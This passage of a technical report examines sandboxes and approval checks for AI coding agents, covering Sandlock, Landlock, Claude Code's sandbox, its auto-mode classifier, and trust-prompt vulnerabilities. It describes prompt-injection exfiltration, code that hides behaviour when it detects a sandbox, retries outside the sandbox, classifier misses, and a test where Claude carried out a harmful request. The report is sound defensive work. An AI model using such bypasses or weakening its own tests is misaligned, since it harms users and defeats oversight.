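| Compiled | C++ | Has a compiler check syntax and types | Wrong results, and any error that appears only when the program runs |
| Linted | R | Parses the script and looks for suspicious patterns | Wrong results, run-time errors, and many type errors |

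Even "executed" means only that a run finished without an error. The script may still have used the wrong column or unit, so Fischer and colleagues leave the final check to the user. Munin returns the figure with the code because a person can spot an inverted trend in a plot more easily than a wrong number in a sentence.

When a Python script fails, the model gets at most three attempts to repair it, and Munin stops sooner if the same error comes back. The tests come from the specification or from a separate generation step, because a model that wrote its own tests could weaken them to pass.

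None of the labels means that code is safe. Munin delivers a script with its data so that the user can run it elsewhere, possibly on a computer without a sandbox. C++ labelled "compiled" and R labelled "linted" have never run, so their first run may have access to the user's files and network. An earlier run in the sandbox helps only partly, because a hostile Python script can check for a network and finish cleanly if there isn't one, hiding what it would otherwise do.

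Fischer and colleagues report no test of the code sandbox or of the labels. Their evaluation measures how well Munin answers questions about papers.

### Landlock and the limits it can set

Sandlock doesn't need an image or namespaces. It gets most of its file protection from Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program restrict itself. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2025), the kernel's documentation, describes the feature's goal as restricting "ambient rights", such as the general access to files and networks that a process gets from its user.

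A program specifies which kinds of access the kernel should restrict, such as reading and writing files. It then adds rules for what should remain possible, for example reading anything under `/usr`, and has the kernel apply the rules to the program itself. The connector it starts inherits the restrictions and cannot remove them. The kernel still makes its usual permission checks, so a Landlock rule cannot grant access that the user didn't have.

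Landlock can distinguish files by location, which a seccomp filter cannot do. Unlike Bubblewrap, it leaves the private SSH key in the connector's file tree, so the connector may be able to tell that the key exists, but an attempt to open it fails with "Permission denied".

Landlock's network rules apply to ports rather than hosts. A rule can limit the connector to port 443, which web servers use for encrypted traffic, but the connector can still contact any server on that port.

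The available protections depend on the kernel version. The program described in *Sandlock* won't start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, the version it requires for Landlock to restrict files, TCP ports, signals and some local sockets. The Linux kernel's *Landlock* page instead recommends a "best-effort" approach that uses whatever protections the kernel has. That makes sense for limiting the damage from bugs in a trusted program. With code that nobody has read, it is safer to refuse to run, since the user might otherwise rely on a limit that isn't there.

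Sandlock's developers have since relaxed this rule. Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026), from August, still requires Linux 6.12 by default, but its settings can weaken or disable the newer protections so that a sandbox can run on older kernels. The kernel's Landlock page now also lists rights for UDP, a protocol that Sandlock's developers had to control by other means in May.

### Sandlock's policy and supervisor

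A Sandlock policy applies to one command or one stage of a longer task. It lists the files the command may read and write and the network addresses it may contact, and it sets limits on memory, processes and processor use. Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp for every rule it can, and the kernel enforces those rules on its own. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the program does as it runs.

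Whether to allow a connection to a named host is one of these decisions. A seccomp filter can't check the address, because the connector passes it as a pointer. Linux can instead pause the call and notify the supervisor, which copies the address from the connector's memory. The supervisor checks its copy and makes the connection itself, using a duplicate of the connector's socket. If it only approved the call, the kernel would read the address again, and another thread in the connector could have changed it after the check.

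Sandlock looks up each permitted host name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the resulting address, so later changes to the name's address record can't redirect the connector to another machine. The policy has to list each host by its full name and can't use a single entry to allow all of a company's subdomains.

The host application can also tighten the policy while a command runs, for example by allowing network access during a package installation and removing it when the test program starts. *Sandlock* warns that recognising a program by name is useful only as a signal, since hostile code can rename a tool or reimplement it. CodeAlchemy's method is cruder but easier to reason about, because ending all processes also closes their connections.

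Sandlock can also keep file changes in a separate layer until the host application accepts or discards them. It has no equivalent for network traffic, though its developers suggest holding back outgoing web requests until the host application approves the stage.

Sandlock's developers assume that the code inside the sandbox may be hostile or may be processing hostile data. They trust the kernel, the supervisor and the program that runs the agent. Their threat model excludes kernel bugs, attackers who already have special privileges on the machine, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing) and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Sandlock's own memory limit counts the address space a program requests, which is enough for a buggy script but protects less well against an attacker than a control group does. For machines that several hostile customers share, the developers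 recommend a small virtual machine instead.

### What a process sandbox costs to run

The developers measured Sandlock on a laptop-class processor with 8 GB of memory, running Linux 6.18. They compared it with no sandbox and with Docker running as root, the more favourable setting for Docker. To measure start-up time, they ran `/bin/echo`, which prints a line and exits, and took the median of 20 runs after a warm-up. To measure overhead while a program runs, they used Redis, an in-memory database, and took the median of five runs, each with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients. They also sent 256-byte messages back and forth between two sandboxed programs, with the supervisor checking every message sent under Sandlock.

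| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and finish `/bin/echo` | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Redis delay that 99% of requests stay within | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |
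| Round trip for a supervised message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

An agent that runs 30 short commands a minute would spend about 8 seconds per minute starting Docker containers, while Sandlock would add less than a fifth of a second. The difference doesn't matter for a connector that runs once a night.

The Redis test used the default static rules, which the kernel enforces without the supervisor, so many real policies would perform worse. Under a policy that names permitted hosts, network calls go through the supervisor, and Docker was faster in that case. The extra 35 microseconds per message hardly matter for a connector that waits a tenth of a second for a remote server, but they could matter for a program that exchanges thousands of small messages with a local database.

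*Sandlock* also lists start-up times of about 30 milliseconds for Bubblewrap and similar tools, 200 for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker. It doesn't describe any test that produced these figures, so the evidence for Sandlock's speed comes only from a comparison with Docker on one machine.

The developers also ran ten checks of Sandlock's limits, and all gave the expected result. Sandlock refused reads, writes and connections outside the policy, allowed those inside it, and enforced its process and memory limits. The checks confirm that the rules work in ordinary use, but none involved a deliberate attempt to bypass them.

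### Keeping untrusted content away from the network

A sandbox for a whole agent often has to allow access to private data, content from strangers, and a way to send messages out. *Sandlock* calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term it takes from the developer Simon Willison. A prompt injection in a web page can then direct the agent to send the private data out, and the sandbox may allow every step.

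The developers propose splitting the task into stages with different limits, so that no stage has both network access and untrusted content. The stages run as separate processes, and data passes between them only through a pipe, a one-way channel that the kernel provides.

Suppose an agent reads customers' emails and updates a ticketing service in two stages. The first stage can read the emails but has no network access. It outputs a ticket number and one of four permitted statuses. The second stage can contact the ticketing service but receives only those two values. An email with planted instructions might make the first stage choose the wrong status, but it could not make the second stage send the customer list to a stranger.

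The protection comes largely from the narrow format. If the first stage could pass a free-text summary, the summary could contain the planted instructions, and a language model in the second stage might follow them. *Sandlock* acknowledges that it limits what each stage can do but not what passes through the pipe. It also cannot tell whether the author has divided the task sensibly. One of the ten checks confirmed that a stage without permission to read a private directory could not read it, but the developers did not test the arrangement against prompt injection.

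The rule is also hard to follow literally. Something has to download the web page, so the stage with network access must at least handle its bytes. In the electricity connector's second design, the host application handles them without interpreting them. A remote language model causes a similar problem because the stage that reads the emails needs a connection to the model's provider. The host application can make that call for the stage, but the provider still receives the content, and the host application has to handle the reply safely. A group that runs its own model, as Munin's users do, can avoid sending the emails to anyone.

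### Work that still needs a connection

Munin's evaluation gives some idea of how much a strict network limit can reduce accuracy. Fischer and colleagues ran the assistant on 199 questions about biology papers, once with web access and once with only the local collection. Without web access, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 66.3% with Qwen3.8-27B and from 86.9% to 70.4% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The web access setting controls the assistant's search tools and is separate from the code sandbox, which never has a network.

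Most of the loss came from questions the assistant declined to answer. Qwen3.8 left 55 questions unanswered without web access and got 41 of them right with it. The models also kept requesting web searches while access was off, so an instruction to stay offline would evidently not have been enough. A check in Munin's code refused each request before it left the machine.

Package installation is the easiest case for connectors. The host application can install everything before the untrusted program runs, as CodeAlchemy does, or an operator can build an image in advance. Either way, the user has to trust the package's author and trust the registry to deliver the right package. If the installation code runs with a network connection, the user also has to trust that data won't leak out through the registry.

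A connector, though, is meant to work with a live service. Developers can record some of the service's responses and test the parsing code against them offline. They can find a parser that crashes on an empty field this way, but not a change the service made to its date format after the recording. Detecting that change requires contacting the service, and whoever allows the connection trusts the service with the requests and any key they carry.

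Debugging is harder to plan for because nobody knows in advance which connection will help. Munin's three repair attempts work offline because a script with a programming error fails the same way each time, but a connector may fail only when the real service rejects a login or returns a second page of results. The host application can make the failing request and give the agent a copy of the response with keys and personal data removed. If the agent needs to experiment directly, it can use a test account on one declared host, which exposes much less than the customer's own account. The host application can then close the connection before the connector handles real data.

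## Claude Code: a sandbox on the developer's own machine

CodeAlchemy and MuninAI run generated code on machines that their operators prepared for it. Claude Code usually works on a developer's own computer, where the project it edits is stored alongside SSH keys, cloud credentials and unrelated documents. It also needs many of the tools installed there, such as compilers, package managers and version control, so an empty file tree or a fixed image would often hinder it. Anthropic at first relied on the developer's approval to control the agent and added a sandbox when that worked badly.

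### Why approval prompts were not enough

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were developers who could read a command and judge its risk. Within weeks, it saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as prompts add up. Its telemetry showed that users approved about 93% of prompts.

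The 93% is the share of prompts that users approved, and it doesn't show how many of the approved commands were dangerous. Most were presumably routine, and an attentive user would approve those too, so the figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than real developers, so real developers may refuse more often, but that doesn't explain the decline within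 a session as easily.

The same post gives a newer approval rate of 97% for permission prompts. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything out of habit. They may look more closely when a request is rare and covers a whole task.

Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025. It let Claude Code run commands inside fixed limits without asking about each one. Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts among its own staff, whose work may not be typical.

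Both figures come from Anthropic, and neither measures harm prevented. A sandbox that allowed every action would reduce prompts even more.

### One command, from the agent to the kernel

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to test the electricity connector, and the model proposes a shell command that starts the test program. Claude Code, the host application, first checks the command's text against its permission rules, which can block the command or force a prompt. Some deletions of important directories also need the normal approval. If the sandbox is on in auto-allow mode, most other commands start without a prompt. A second mode keeps the usual prompts and applies the same file and network limits.

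On Linux, Claude Code starts the command through Bubblewrap. On macOS, it uses Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandbox framework, which limits a process to the operations its profile permits. Any program that the test program starts inherits the limits, even if Claude Code never read that program's contents.

The tests then try to download a reading from `readings.example`. On Linux the sandbox has its own network namespace, with no device connected to the outside. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* describes how traffic can still leave. Unix sockets connect the sandbox to two proxies outside it, one for web traffic and one for SOCKS5, a more general proxy protocol. A small relay program called socat carries the traffic. An optional seccomp filter stops commands from opening their own Unix sockets, which could otherwise connect them to services on the machine.

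The proxy finds that `readings.example` is not on the allowed list, so Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow it. If the developer agrees, the host is added to the list and later commands can use it without another prompt. Deciding whether to trust a host takes less reading than reviewing a long shell command, but the developer still needs to know who owns the host.

The proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the host name that the sandboxed program supplies, and it does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that code might therefore reach an unlisted host through a listed one, and that broad entries such as `github.com` can let data out. An organisation that needs a stronger limit can substitute its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. All traffic is then readable on that proxy, so the proxy needs careful protection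 too.

### The defaults

Anthropic updated the sandbox documentation in October 2026. The table takes the defaults from that update and the description of read access and environment variables from the June version, which covers them more fully.

| Question | Default | Stricter choice |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to turn it on | An administrator can require it |
| What can commands read? | Almost the whole computer, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials` | Deny chosen paths, or everything outside the working directories |
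| What can they write? | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added | Deny chosen paths within these |
| Which environment variables do they get? | Those of Claude Code, including any keys stored there | Remove named variables |
| Which hosts can they contact? | None without approval | Refuse unlisted hosts without asking |
| What if the sandbox cannot start? | Commands run without it | `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit |
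| What if the sandbox blocks a command? | Claude may try it again outside | `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` disables the retry |

By default, Claude Code runs code without a sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, whereas the host application should refuse to run the electricity connector in that situation. On Linux, the sandbox will fail to start if socat is missing. Claude Code shows a warning, but that does little for an automated job that nobody is watching. The default is probably reasonable for a tool that has to work on many kinds of machine, but poor for anyone who turned the sandbox on because they didn't trust the code.

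When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In the ordinary manual mode, the developer sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. But Anthropic notes that an existing rule that approves the command also approves the retry. A developer who allowed every `curl` command to avoid prompts about downloads has therefore also allowed `curl` to run outside the sandbox without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written at least one rule approving shell commands in advance.

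Users can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox, such as Docker, which doesn't work inside it. But Docker acts on files in the project directory that Claude can edit, so a command on this list can do whatever Claude has written into those files, with the developer's full access.

### Why broad reading matters

Claude Code's sandbox starts with nearly everything readable and leaves the user to block specific locations, whereas the electricity connector's sandbox started from an empty file tree. Broad read access makes it much easier to run a developer's existing tools, which read settings and libraries from many places. But a secret can be exposed if the user forgets to add its location to the denylist.

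In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that a compromised Claude Code could not steal the user's SSH keys. The default settings let a hostile test program read the keys, so only the network limit prevents their theft, and a single approved host that accepts uploads is enough for the keys to be sent out.

A key can also leave the computer if the test program simply prints it. Claude Code sends command output to the model, which normally runs on servers operated by Anthropic or another provider. Anthropic notes that isolation doesn't change what goes to the model. Once the key is in the model's context, Claude's web tools, which the sandbox's proxy doesn't control, could pass it on.

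The following settings, from Anthropic, close the home directory to shell commands but leave the project readable:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The dot refers to the project only if these lines are in the project's own settings file. In the user's general settings, it refers to Claude Code's configuration directory, so the project becomes unreadable. Tools that keep their configuration in the home directory may also stop working until the user allows access to those paths.

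### What stays outside

The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, which Claude Code itself checks before a tool runs. The `denyRead` entry above stops a shell command from printing an SSH key but doesn't stop the built-in Read tool. The University of Vermont explains this difference to its users and recommends permission rules for files that Claude should never touch. Permission rules are the better choice for secrets because when a rule denies reading, Claude Code also adds it to the sandbox's list, so one entry blocks both shell commands and the Read tool.

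Local MCP servers and hooks also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point, such as after a file edit. Some earlier versions could run a project's hooks before the user had agreed to trust the project. So the sandbox limits the electricity connector's Python file when it runs as a shell command, but not when the developer installs it as a local MCP server. Plugins can add more such code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the November version, reports that a plugin can contain a "mod" that runs inside Claude Code itself. The sandbox can't contain a mod because Claude Code builds it around individual commands.

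The remedy is to put the whole Claude Code process inside a boundary. Anthropic publishes the code behind its sandbox as a separate package, sandbox-runtime, which can wrap any program in the same Bubblewrap or Seatbelt limits. A container or virtual machine can also enclose the whole process. Anthropic considers the per-command sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended runs. The outer boundary has to allow more than the per-command sandbox does, because Claude Code must be able to contact its model provider and write its own configuration. Every program inside has the same access unless the user adds narrower rules. A developer who is worried about one MCP server can instead run just that server through sandbox-runtime.

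### An empty list that did not block the network

Before version 0.0.16, sandbox-runtime did not properly enforce the network limit when a policy allowed no domains, which should be the strictest setting, so sandboxed code could make outside requests. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) dates the advisory to 4 December 2025, about six weeks after the launch post, and lists version 0.0.16 as the fix. Claude Code builds its sandbox on this package, so the flaw probably affected its users too.

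The advisory attributes the flaw to the sandboxing logic and doesn't mention any fault in Bubblewrap, Seatbelt or the kernel. Such code translates a user's policy into the settings the operating system enforces, so it is part of the trusted computing base. An empty list is easy to mishandle because a program can treat it as either "allow nothing" or "no policy set".

*CVE-2025-66479* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw a low 1.8 out of 10. That may be fair for most users, because a typical policy lists at least one domain, but it understates the problem for someone who left the list empty to run hostile code offline. The strictest setting gave that person the weakest protection, probably with no error message, since commands that need the network would have worked.

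A user can detect this kind of failure by trying something the policy forbids. Anthropic now recommends a similar check, in which the user asks Claude to run a few commands and sees whether the sandbox blocks them. Claude has to run the commands because those the user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. Sandbox-runtime also won't start if its settings file is empty or invalid. If the default file is missing, it starts with the network blocked, according to Anthropic, which is the safer response to a missing policy.

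### When the user supplies the harmful request

In a controlled internal exercise in February 2026, an employee was tricked into giving Claude Code a harmful request that looked like routine work. Anthropic reports that Claude carried out the request in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result is not an estimate of how often Claude follows harmful requests in general.

Anthropic's defences in the model compare an action with what the user asked for, so they didn't help here, where the user had asked for the action. The remaining defences were limits on reading the credentials and contacting the outside server, which apply regardless of anyone's intention.

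The default sandbox would have provided only part of this protection. It leaves common credential files readable and prompts the user to approve new hosts. In this case, the user had just been persuaded that the task was legitimate. A company that wants to enforce the limit has to prevent employees from approving new hosts, which it can do with `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, a setting that blocks every host an administrator hasn't listed. The company also has to deny access to credential files and disable the retry outside the sandbox, since either omission could undo the protection.

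### Auto mode: a model as the approver

Anthropic's other answer to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a second language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code allows simple reads and edits within the project without a check. It sends other actions to this model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision with a bias towards blocking. If the model decides to block, it reconsiders the action with written reasoning, and the second decision replaces the first.

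The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain planted instructions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed about nine of 52 real cases from inside the company. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the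 user had agreed to. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison comes closer to measuring harm than the figures on prompts do, but a model graded the sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

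Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded against those models with neither auto mode nor permission prompts, so the tests are a weak measure of what the classifier adds.

The evidence is fairly good that auto mode is safer than a tired person clicking through prompts, but auto mode isn't a substitute for a sandbox. Anthropic describes it as one layer inside a sandbox. In the February exercise, the user had made the request, and a check based on the user's wishes is weakest in that situation. Anthropic has since designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets or code to outside parties, even if the user asks, but it still has to recognise when that is happening.

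By default, however, Claude Code relies on the classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except in a configuration used with health data. The sandbox was still off by default in the October documentation. With these defaults, therefore, a model judges each risky action, but no operating-system sandbox limits what an approved command can do.

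### How other coding agents isolate commands

Other developers of coding agents made different choices. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven systems, mostly from July 2026 releases. Its data on Claude Code come from a source snapshot dated March.

| Agent | Isolation | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS | The user has to turn it on |
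| Codex (OpenAI) | Bubblewrap on Linux, with Landlock as an older fallback; Seatbelt on macOS; processes with reduced rights on Windows | Keeps version-control data and its own settings read-only, even inside a writable directory |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Docker, Bubblewrap, gVisor or LXC containers on Linux; Seatbelt on macOS; processes with reduced rights on Windows | Removes likely credentials from the environment before each command |
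| OpenHands (open source) | Docker or Apptainer containers, or a remote or cloud workspace | Puts the agent's workspace in a separate environment |

Codex and Gemini CLI can sandbox commands on native Windows, where Claude Code runs them without a sandbox. Gemini CLI also removes credentials, which addresses a gap in Claude Code's defaults, but it looks for suspicious names and values, so it could miss a key stored under an unusual name. Google stopped offering Gemini CLI to consumers in June 2026 but kept it for some business customers.

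OpenHands can sandbox a whole workspace, which avoids much of the confusion about which tools a file rule covers. But someone has to supply that workspace with everything the project needs, whereas Claude Code can use the tools already on the developer's machine.

Several of the eleven systems have no built-in sandbox. The developers of one, Pi, left a sandbox out on purpose, arguing that a partial one inside the agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Claude Code's sandbox is stronger than the kind they had in mind because the operating system enforces it. Their concern still applies to a developer who turns it on and assumes it also covers plugins and MCP servers.

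Barbaste and colleagues examined how the systems are built without trying to break them, so the table can't show which sandbox best resists attack. They found that operating-system sandboxing takes thousands of lines of code wherever developers build it natively. Anthropic and OpenAI both reduced that work by building on Bubblewrap, but each still had to write the code that turns a user's settings into limits. The empty-list flaw in sandbox-runtime arose in that code.

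## Files the host trusts: project settings and sandbox output

Claude Code runs outside the sandbox it builds, with the developer's full permissions, and it reads files that other people wrote. Code editors, version-control programs and any host application that collects a connector's records do the same. If one of these programs acts on a malicious file, the harm happens outside the sandbox, even though every limit on the sandboxed code still holds.

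### Settings read before consent

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic. In three of them, code ran before the user had agreed to anything.

Developers often download a stranger's project just to look at it, for example to review a proposed change. When Claude Code starts in a new folder, it asks whether the user trusts that folder. But a project can include its own settings file, which can define hooks, and events happened in this order:

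1. Claude Code opened the folder.
2. It read the project's settings and acted on them, which could include running a hook.
3. It asked whether the user trusted the folder.

By the third step, it was too late for the user to refuse. Anthropic fixed each case by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it parses the project's settings or runs anything they define. A stricter sandbox would not have helped, because hooks run outside it. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration as they would a request from the internet.

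Anthropic doesn't identify the three reports, but three public advisories from the same period seem to fit. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes project code that could run before the user accepted the prompt. In GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), the code ran through Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. When Claude Code checked Yarn's version, Yarn loaded the project's configuration, which can run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (2026) describes how a project's settings, without any project code, could redirect Claude Code's requests before the prompt appeared and expose the user's API key. Version 2.0.65 fixed this.

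The prompt's wording was also a problem, and Anthropic rewrote it. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the original prompt asked whether the user trusted the files but didn't explain that answering "yes" allowed Claude Code to execute them without asking again.

Similar errors recurred in 2026. In March, OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) reported that Claude Code read a project's settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt, so a project could suppress it. Version 2.1.53 fixed that. In April, OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) reported that Claude Code had relied on a file in the repository to determine whether the user trusted the folder, without validating the file's contents. Both flaws have a severity score of 7.7 out of 10, compared with 5.3 for the January flaw.

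Deferring one parsing step fixes only one path through the program, and other paths can have the same fault. A more durable rule is that nothing inside a folder may influence whether the program asks about that folder.

Claude Code saves trust for each directory, according to Anthropic, so a user who accepts a project presumably also accepts hooks added in later updates, without having seen them. MCP servers in the project's configuration have a separate approval prompt. The documentation describes the trust prompt only for interactive sessions, so an automated job needs some other check. The security guide for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, recommends opening unfamiliar projects in its Restricted Mode and checking their tasks, hooks and server commands before trusting them.

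### The host application's parsing code

A host application that runs connectors has to read an untrusted manifest before it can start the sandbox. After the run, it reads the connector's records, logs and generated files, which are also untrusted. The code that parses all of these runs with the user's permissions and is part of the trusted computing base. A memory-safety bug in that code could give a hostile connector control of the host application even if Bubblewrap works correctly.

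The host application has to parse some of the manifest before asking for consent, because the person deciding needs to see the declared hosts. It can display the manifest without acting on it, and should not start any program or contact any server the manifest names until the person agrees.

The host application should also parse as little as possible. In the second design for the electricity connector, for example, the host reads only simple records.

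### Data-only formats and formats that run code

JSON is a text format for numbers, strings, lists and named fields, and an ordinary JSON parser creates only those. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call functions. If the host application loads a pickle file from a connector, it is in effect running the connector's code outside the sandbox. Checking the object after loading doesn't help, because any code in the file has already run, just as Claude Code's hooks had run before the trust prompt appeared.

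The risk from other formats depends on the program that opens them. Some YAML loaders create only plain data, while others can construct arbitrary Python objects. A spreadsheet can contain formulas or macros, and a JavaScript configuration file is a program.

With a data-only format, the host application can check every record against a schema, which is a description of the fields and values it accepts. A strict schema for simple invoice records might look like this:

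```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "number": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 99999999},
    "currency": {"enum": ["EUR", "GBP"]},
    "cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": -100000000, "maximum": 100000000}
  },
  "required": ["number", "currency", "cents"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last setting rejects any field that the schema doesn't name. The amount may be negative because credit notes are negative invoices. No field accepts free text, so a connector has little room for planted instructions or hidden data. The host application should reject a record that doesn't match rather than try to repair it.

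The host application should then use the same object it checked. When a field name is repeated, some JSON libraries keep the first value and others keep the last. If one library checks the text and another parses it again for use, the second may return a value the host never checked.

A schema alone would probably not have stopped the flaw that exposed API keys, because an attacker's server address can be a valid string. The host application also has to decide which settings an untrusted file may control. A project might reasonably set code indentation, but not the server that receives the user's key.

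### Sizes, links and text

A parser can run out of memory on a very large input before any schema check begins. The host application should therefore count bytes as it reads, stop at a fixed limit, and cap the number of records and the depth of nested lists. For compressed files, the byte limit has to apply to the expanded data, since 10 MB can expand to about 10 GB. The output directory needs its own limit because a writable bind mount doesn't cap how much a connector can write, and a faulty connector could fill the host's disk.

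A connector could also leave a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path, where the host application expects the invoices. Inside the sandbox, a link to the user's SSH key leads nowhere because the key isn't in that file tree. The host application can access the whole tree, so it could follow the link and import the key as if it were output. Anthropic therefore warns that a program must resolve links to find where a path leads before it checks whether that location is inside the permitted folder.

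If the connector is still running, it can replace a file after the host application checks it but before the application opens it. The application can prevent this by waiting until every process in the sandbox has ended. On Linux, it can also use the `openat2` system call, which can refuse links, or any path that leaves a chosen directory, as it opens the file. The application should accept only regular files, because opening a named pipe can leave it waiting forever.

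The host application should treat all text in the output as data. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, recommends cleaning file names, document titles and other outside strings before using them on a command line. Having the host application choose its own file names is safer still. A customer's name that is harmless in a database can become code in a web page or a formula in a spreadsheet, so each program that uses the text has to handle it correctly. Logs need the same care, since a line break can create a false entry and control characters can change what an administrator sees in a terminal.

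An error message that is safe for a host application to print can also expose an agent to prompt injection if the application passes it to the agent for debugging. The VS Code guide advises treating returned content as data and not as authorisation for other actions, but nothing in a model strictly enforces that distinction. Anthropic warns of a related mistake in systems with several agents, where one agent trusts another's output more than a raw web page because the output came from inside the system.

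### The NVIDIA controls

The NVIDIA AI Red Team attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses. In January 2026, it published three controls it considers required for coding agents and six it recommends.

| Control from NVIDIA | Level | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good hosts | Required | Prevent data theft and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | Protect files that run automatically |
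| Block writes to agent configuration files everywhere | Required | Protect hooks, skills and local MCP settings |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hide secrets and other information about the machine |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Cover hooks, MCP servers and other tools |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualisation | Recommended | Protect the host from kernel bugs |
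| Ask the user each time an action would break a limit | Recommended | Stop an attacker from reusing an old approval |
| Supply only the secrets that a task needs | Recommended | Limit what an attacker can steal |
| Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Stop secrets and code from accumulating |

The list is based on the team's experience, and the post gives no measurements of how much each control helps. It also doesn't cover harm from inaccurate or manipulated output, which NVIDIA leaves to the user, so a company could adopt all nine controls and still load a connector's pickle file on the host.

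NVIDIA's rule on configuration files comes closest to this problem. These files are often inside the workspace, where an agent normally needs to write. A changed settings file may do nothing during the current session and then start a hook outside the sandbox at the next launch. The trust prompt won't help if the developer has already trusted the folder. If the developer commits the file to a shared repository, it reaches everyone who clones the project. NVIDIA therefore wants the editor to offer no way to approve such a write, so that only the user, editing by hand, can change these files.

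Anthropic's sandbox-runtime package applies part of this rule by default. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, it blocks writes at the top level of a project to Git hooks, the project's MCP configuration, Claude Code's custom commands and agents, and shell start-up files. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, so it also protects repositories that the agent creates later. On Linux it builds the list of protected paths once, at launch, and doesn't cover those repositories. Anthropic tells Linux users to review anything an unattended session created. Users who run all of Claude Code inside the package have to block some other configuration paths themselves.

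Pillar Security reported in July 2026 that host tools had trusted files that several coding agents wrote inside their sandboxes, according to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*.

A list of protected files will always be incomplete for a coding agent, because ordinary build scripts and tests also run on the developer's machine. NVIDIA's July post advises never mounting anything writable into a path that is later executed. That works well for a connector that returns records, but a coding agent's output is code that someone intends to run. That code has to run in a sandbox again, or someone has to check it before it runs outside one.

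### A live folder or a separate copy

An agent's output is useful only if something outside the sandbox reads it. By default, Claude Code uses a live shared folder, where the agent and the developer's tools work on the same files. The developer can see each change immediately and correct the agent early, but other programs can read the change too. According to Anthropic, language servers, which analyse code for an editor, run outside Claude Code's sandbox. They could process a file before the developer has looked at it.

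When the agent works in a separate copy of the files, it changes only that copy. The host application compares the copy with the original and merges the accepted changes into the folder that other tools use.

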